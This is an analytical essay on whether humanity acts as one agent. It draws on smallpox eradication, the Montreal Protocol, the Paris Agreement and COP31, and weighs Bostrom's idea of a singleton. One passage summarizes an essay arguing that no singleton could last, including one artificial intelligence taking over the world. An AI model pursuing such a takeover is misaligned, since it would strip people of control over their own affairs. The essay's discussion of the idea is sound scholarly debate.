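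Humans collectively have something close to both powers over other large animals. No chimpanzee can threaten human supremacy. People decide which land becomes pasture and which becomes a national park, and beekeepers take honey from their bees as a sort of tax. But no single agency holds these powers. Mountain gorillas live in Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and a gorilla that crosses a border comes under a different government with different rangers.

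Humanity has no institution that can reliably make states follow common decisions. North Korea withdrew from the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or authorize force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either. The UN also has trouble collecting dues from a large state that won't pay, and it can't make India and Pakistan accept a border in Kashmir.

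Bostrom thinks Earth will probably end up with a singleton, partly because people have organized themselves into ever larger units, from bands to nation states and international bodies. The recent record is more mixed. The UN has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193 now, largely because empires broke up, but the number of treaties between states has also grown.

Bostrom says that any singleton could solve global coordination problems, but states have also solved some of them without a singleton.

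### Smallpox

Smallpox killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the world eradicate it. He made the proposal to the World Health Assembly, in which each member state of the World Health Organization (WHO) has one vote. The Assembly agreed the next year but provided little money. In 1966 it narrowly approved a budget for a more intensive campaign, which the American epidemiologist Donald Henderson ran from Geneva.

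The smallpox campaign began with mass vaccination but came to rely on finding each outbreak, isolating the patients and vaccinating everyone around them. This worked because the virus infected only humans and caused a rash that anyone could recognize. Health workers could therefore succeed without everybody's cooperation, as long as they reached the people near each case before the disease spread to them.

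The WHO could not compel governments. It offered them advice, money and smallpox vaccine. Much of the vaccine came from the Soviet Union, which donated more than a billion doses. Somali officials hid an outbreak in 1976 and later accepted help. Some people refused vaccination, and in parts of South Asia, teams occasionally held people down and vaccinated them anyway.

States had little to gain by defecting from the campaign to eradicate smallpox. No government wanted its people to catch the disease, and a country that had eliminated it still had to vaccinate its people and check travellers as long as smallpox survived anywhere. Rich countries therefore had a selfish reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones.

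Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, caught the last natural case of smallpox in October 1977, and the World Health Assembly declared the disease eradicated in 1980. The Soviet Union had proposed eradication, but according to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its biological weapons programme, it also produced the virus by the ton for use in war.

### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in fridges, spray cans and foam. In the upper atmosphere, they release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985, states adopted a framework convention in Vienna that set no binding cuts. Two years later they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

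The parties to the Protocol meet every year. If they can't reach consensus, two-thirds of them can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list, as long as they include a majority of developing countries and a majority of the others. The new timetable then binds every party, even those that voted against it. The parties have always agreed without a vote, but each knows that the others could outvote it. Adding a new chemical is harder, because that binds only the states that ratify the change.

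The parties also have a shared way of finding out what is happening. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) describes the latest review by the Protocol's scientific panel, to which hundreds of experts contribute. (NOAA is the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere.)

The Protocol handles defection in several ways:

- Its members may not trade in the listed chemicals with states that stay outside, so joining became more attractive as more states joined. Bostrom imagines a moral code that could spread across the world in the same way, by telling its followers to favour one another.
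- A fund pays for much of what developing countries spend on replacing the chemicals.
- When Russia admitted in the mid-1990s that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production, other parties arranged money to help it close its factories on a later schedule.

Secret cheating is harder to deal with. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell sharply. The system detected that it was missing its goal and responded, which the two rival firms in an oligopoly could not do as a pair.

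States have phased out 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to World Meteorological Organization (WMO) figures reported in Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). The Antarctic ozone hole's greatest ozone deficit in 2025 was 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million in 1990–2010 (WMO 2026). The hole still varies with the weather, and in 2026 it was the largest in a decade because of an unusually strong polar vortex, a ring of winds around the South Pole. It would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels, says a NASA scientist in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The ozone layer over Antarctica is expected to recover by about 2066, according to an earlier UN assessment cited in Adevărul's *Gaura din stratul de ozon de deasupra Antarcticii a ajuns mai mare*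 (2026).

The problem was also easier to solve than most. A few large chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and they could sell substitutes. American officials calculated in the 1980s that cutting CFCs would benefit the United States even if no other country cut them. The Montreal Protocol is an impressive piece of cooperation, but countries didn't have to overcome the kind of incentives they face over carbon.

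### Carbon

In the Paris Agreement of 2015, states agreed to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. Each government writes its own pledge on how much to cut emissions, and the committee that oversees compliance can't punish a government that breaks it. The United States has now left the agreement twice.

Greenhouse gas emissions in 2025 were equivalent to about 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, almost unchanged from 2024, according to the UN Environment Programme's annual review, which Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) summarizes. The review concludes that warming will exceed 1.5°C, at least temporarily. The table compares the pledges with the path that would exceed that limit by the least. The tonnages are calculated from the review's percentages.

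| | Change from 2025 by 2030 | Change from 2025 by 2035 | Emissions in 2035 (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path with the least excess warming | −18% | −45% | 32 |
| Current pledges, if governments keep them | −5 to −8% | −11 to −15% | 50 to 52 |

If countries kept their climate pledges and continued with similar efforts, the world would warm by 2.6°C by 2100, compared with 2.8°C under current policies, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The gap between pledges and policies appeared to narrow this year, but largely because the review stopped counting the American pledge, which narrows the gap without any country doing more.

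Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels seemed set to fall by 0.4 per cent in 2026, to 38.2 billion tonnes. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to solar and wind power and to the conflict in Iran. The war closed the Strait of Hormuz, so oil became expensive and people burned less of it. Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions see rare decline* (2026) reports that one of the researchers expects emissions to rebound once the tension eases, as they did after the pandemic. Total carbon dioxide emissions were still expected to rise, from 42.8 to 43.3 billion tonnes, because of deforestation, peat fires and other changes in land use.

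Some of this progress is deliberate. China accounts for half of the emissions the world avoids through renewable energy and electric vehicles, and its government has promoted both for years. But an observer who attributed the fall in fossil emissions to humanity's decision in Paris would have overlooked the effect of the war and probably overestimated next year's cuts.

States last tried to decide something together at COP31, the UN climate conference held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. It ended without an overall political agreement, for the first time since 2009. More than 130 parties, including the European Union, rejected a text that left out the need to move away from fossil fuels, according to the European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026). Oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, had blocked any mention of that need.

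Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, instead blame the EU for insisting on the wording when many developing countries were willing to accept the text. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*, sources in the Turkish presidency say that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade.

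The conference works by consensus, so a few determined parties can block what most parties want, much as a single deputy could in the old Polish parliament. The parties did agree on 36 narrower items, including rules for climate finance. One item they failed to agree on was how to make decisions, and it will return automatically at the next conference.

Carbon is a harder problem than ozone because almost everyone uses fossil fuels and countries face the incentives of the pollution game. Emissions are also very unequal, so governments disagree about who should pay. In Collins's sense, humanity is able to stop warming the planet but has no way of deciding to do so.

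### Who eradicated smallpox?

"Humanity eradicated smallpox" sounds more accurate than "humanity exterminated the moa" because somebody intended to eradicate smallpox, though it is less clear who.

The WHO is the best candidate for a single agent in the eradication of smallpox. Its Assembly adopted the goal by a vote that could overrule some members, and its staff tracked the disease and changed their methods when mass vaccination proved inadequate. But the WHO couldn't have eradicated smallpox alone. National health services employed most of the vaccinators and paid most of the cost. China, then the most populous country, wiped out smallpox within its borders in the 1960s, several years before the People's Republic took its seat in the WHO.

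It seems most accurate to say that the WHO led a campaign in which many states took part, and that this campaign and China's separate effort together rid humanity of the disease. We could also say that the WHO acted on humanity's behalf, as a lawyer acts for a client, except that a client normally chooses the lawyer. Most people in 1966 had no say in the Assembly's vote, and many of the governments that voted had not been chosen by their citizens.

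The parties to the Montreal Protocol come closer to acting as one. Every UN member state has joined, and the parties share a source of information, a goal, and a rule that lets the majority bind the minority. They are a group agent with a narrow purpose by List and Pettit's standard. But the group's members are states, as in the UN General Assembly, so a woman who bought a new fridge in 1995 because her old one had broken wasn't taking part in the group's decision.

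We can't name a comparable agent for carbon. There are governments with climate policies, companies that sell solar panels and cars, and a conference that can act only when no member objects.

### Could one agency govern the world for long?

A singleton might be able to solve such problems if a looser system can't. But Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, an essay aimed mainly at the idea that one artificial intelligence might take over the world, argues that no singleton could last, whether it consisted of people or machines. According to the essay, minds and states hold together to deal with outside resistance and drift apart when that pressure goes. A singleton would have no outside rivals, so its armies, cities and ministries would compete with one another for power. Even if they shared the same ultimate values, each would need money and territory for its own work.

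The essay adds that a ruling agency changes the world until the agency's own values no longer fit it, and gives the American idea of liberty since the eighteenth century as an example. It also cites theorems in logic, such as Gödel's, that limit what a formal system can prove about itself.

Bostrom gives a partial reply, which is that a singleton could include many different agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Its inhabitants could even choose its goals by voting. Sandberg similarly argues that humanity could become autonomous without a single sovereign authority, since we call people autonomous even when they have conflicting impulses. Factions are therefore a problem only if one of them can eventually take away the agency's powers.

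History suggests that factions can be contained for a long time. From the early seventeenth century, the Tokugawa shoguns kept Japan at peace for about 250 years while facing few serious foreign threats. Some 260 lords ruled their own domains, but they had to spend much of their time in the capital and leave their families there as hostages. The system fell in 1868, after American warships forced the country to open its ports and several powerful domains turned against the shogun. Foreign pressure helped to break the system apart, although by the essay's argument it should have held the system together.

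Japan's example doesn't refute the claim that every such order eventually breaks down. Bostrom suggests that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanently stable, but nobody can test that yet. The logical theorems don't settle the question either, because they apply to formal systems that try to prove their own consistency, and a government can keep its provinces in order without such a proof.

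An agent also doesn't have to be permanent. People and companies have goals even though people die and companies go bankrupt. The instability of world governments would count against a permanent singleton, but not against humanity acting as one for a few decades on a problem that most people want to solve.

### Unity that varies from issue to issue

Unity seems to come in degrees. A group is more unified when outvoted members comply, when it can detect and correct its failures, and when its decisions cover more of what its members do. By these measures, the ozone regime is more unified than the climate conference, though nearly the same states belong to both. A single answer to how unified humanity is would therefore tend to hide large differences between issues.

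High unity on separate issues doesn't make humanity one agent unless something also connects the issues. Manufacturers replaced many CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't harm ozone but trap a great deal of heat. The ozone treaty, the Montreal Protocol, thus encouraged the use of gases that climate negotiators were trying to limit. Scientists and diplomats noticed the conflict, and in 2016 the treaty's parties agreed to phase HFCs down. A group agent should resolve clashes between its goals in this way, but the agreement took many years and depended on the ozone treaty's parties being willing to help with a climate problem.

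Humanity also acts only partly as one in its dealings with other species. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted to suspend commercial whaling. Norway lodged an objection, which the rules allow, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed it too. Still, whalers now typically kill fewer than 2,000 large whales a year, down from more than 60,000 a year in the early 1960s. The vote was one cause of this decline, along with the scarcity of whales and the availability of cheaper oils.
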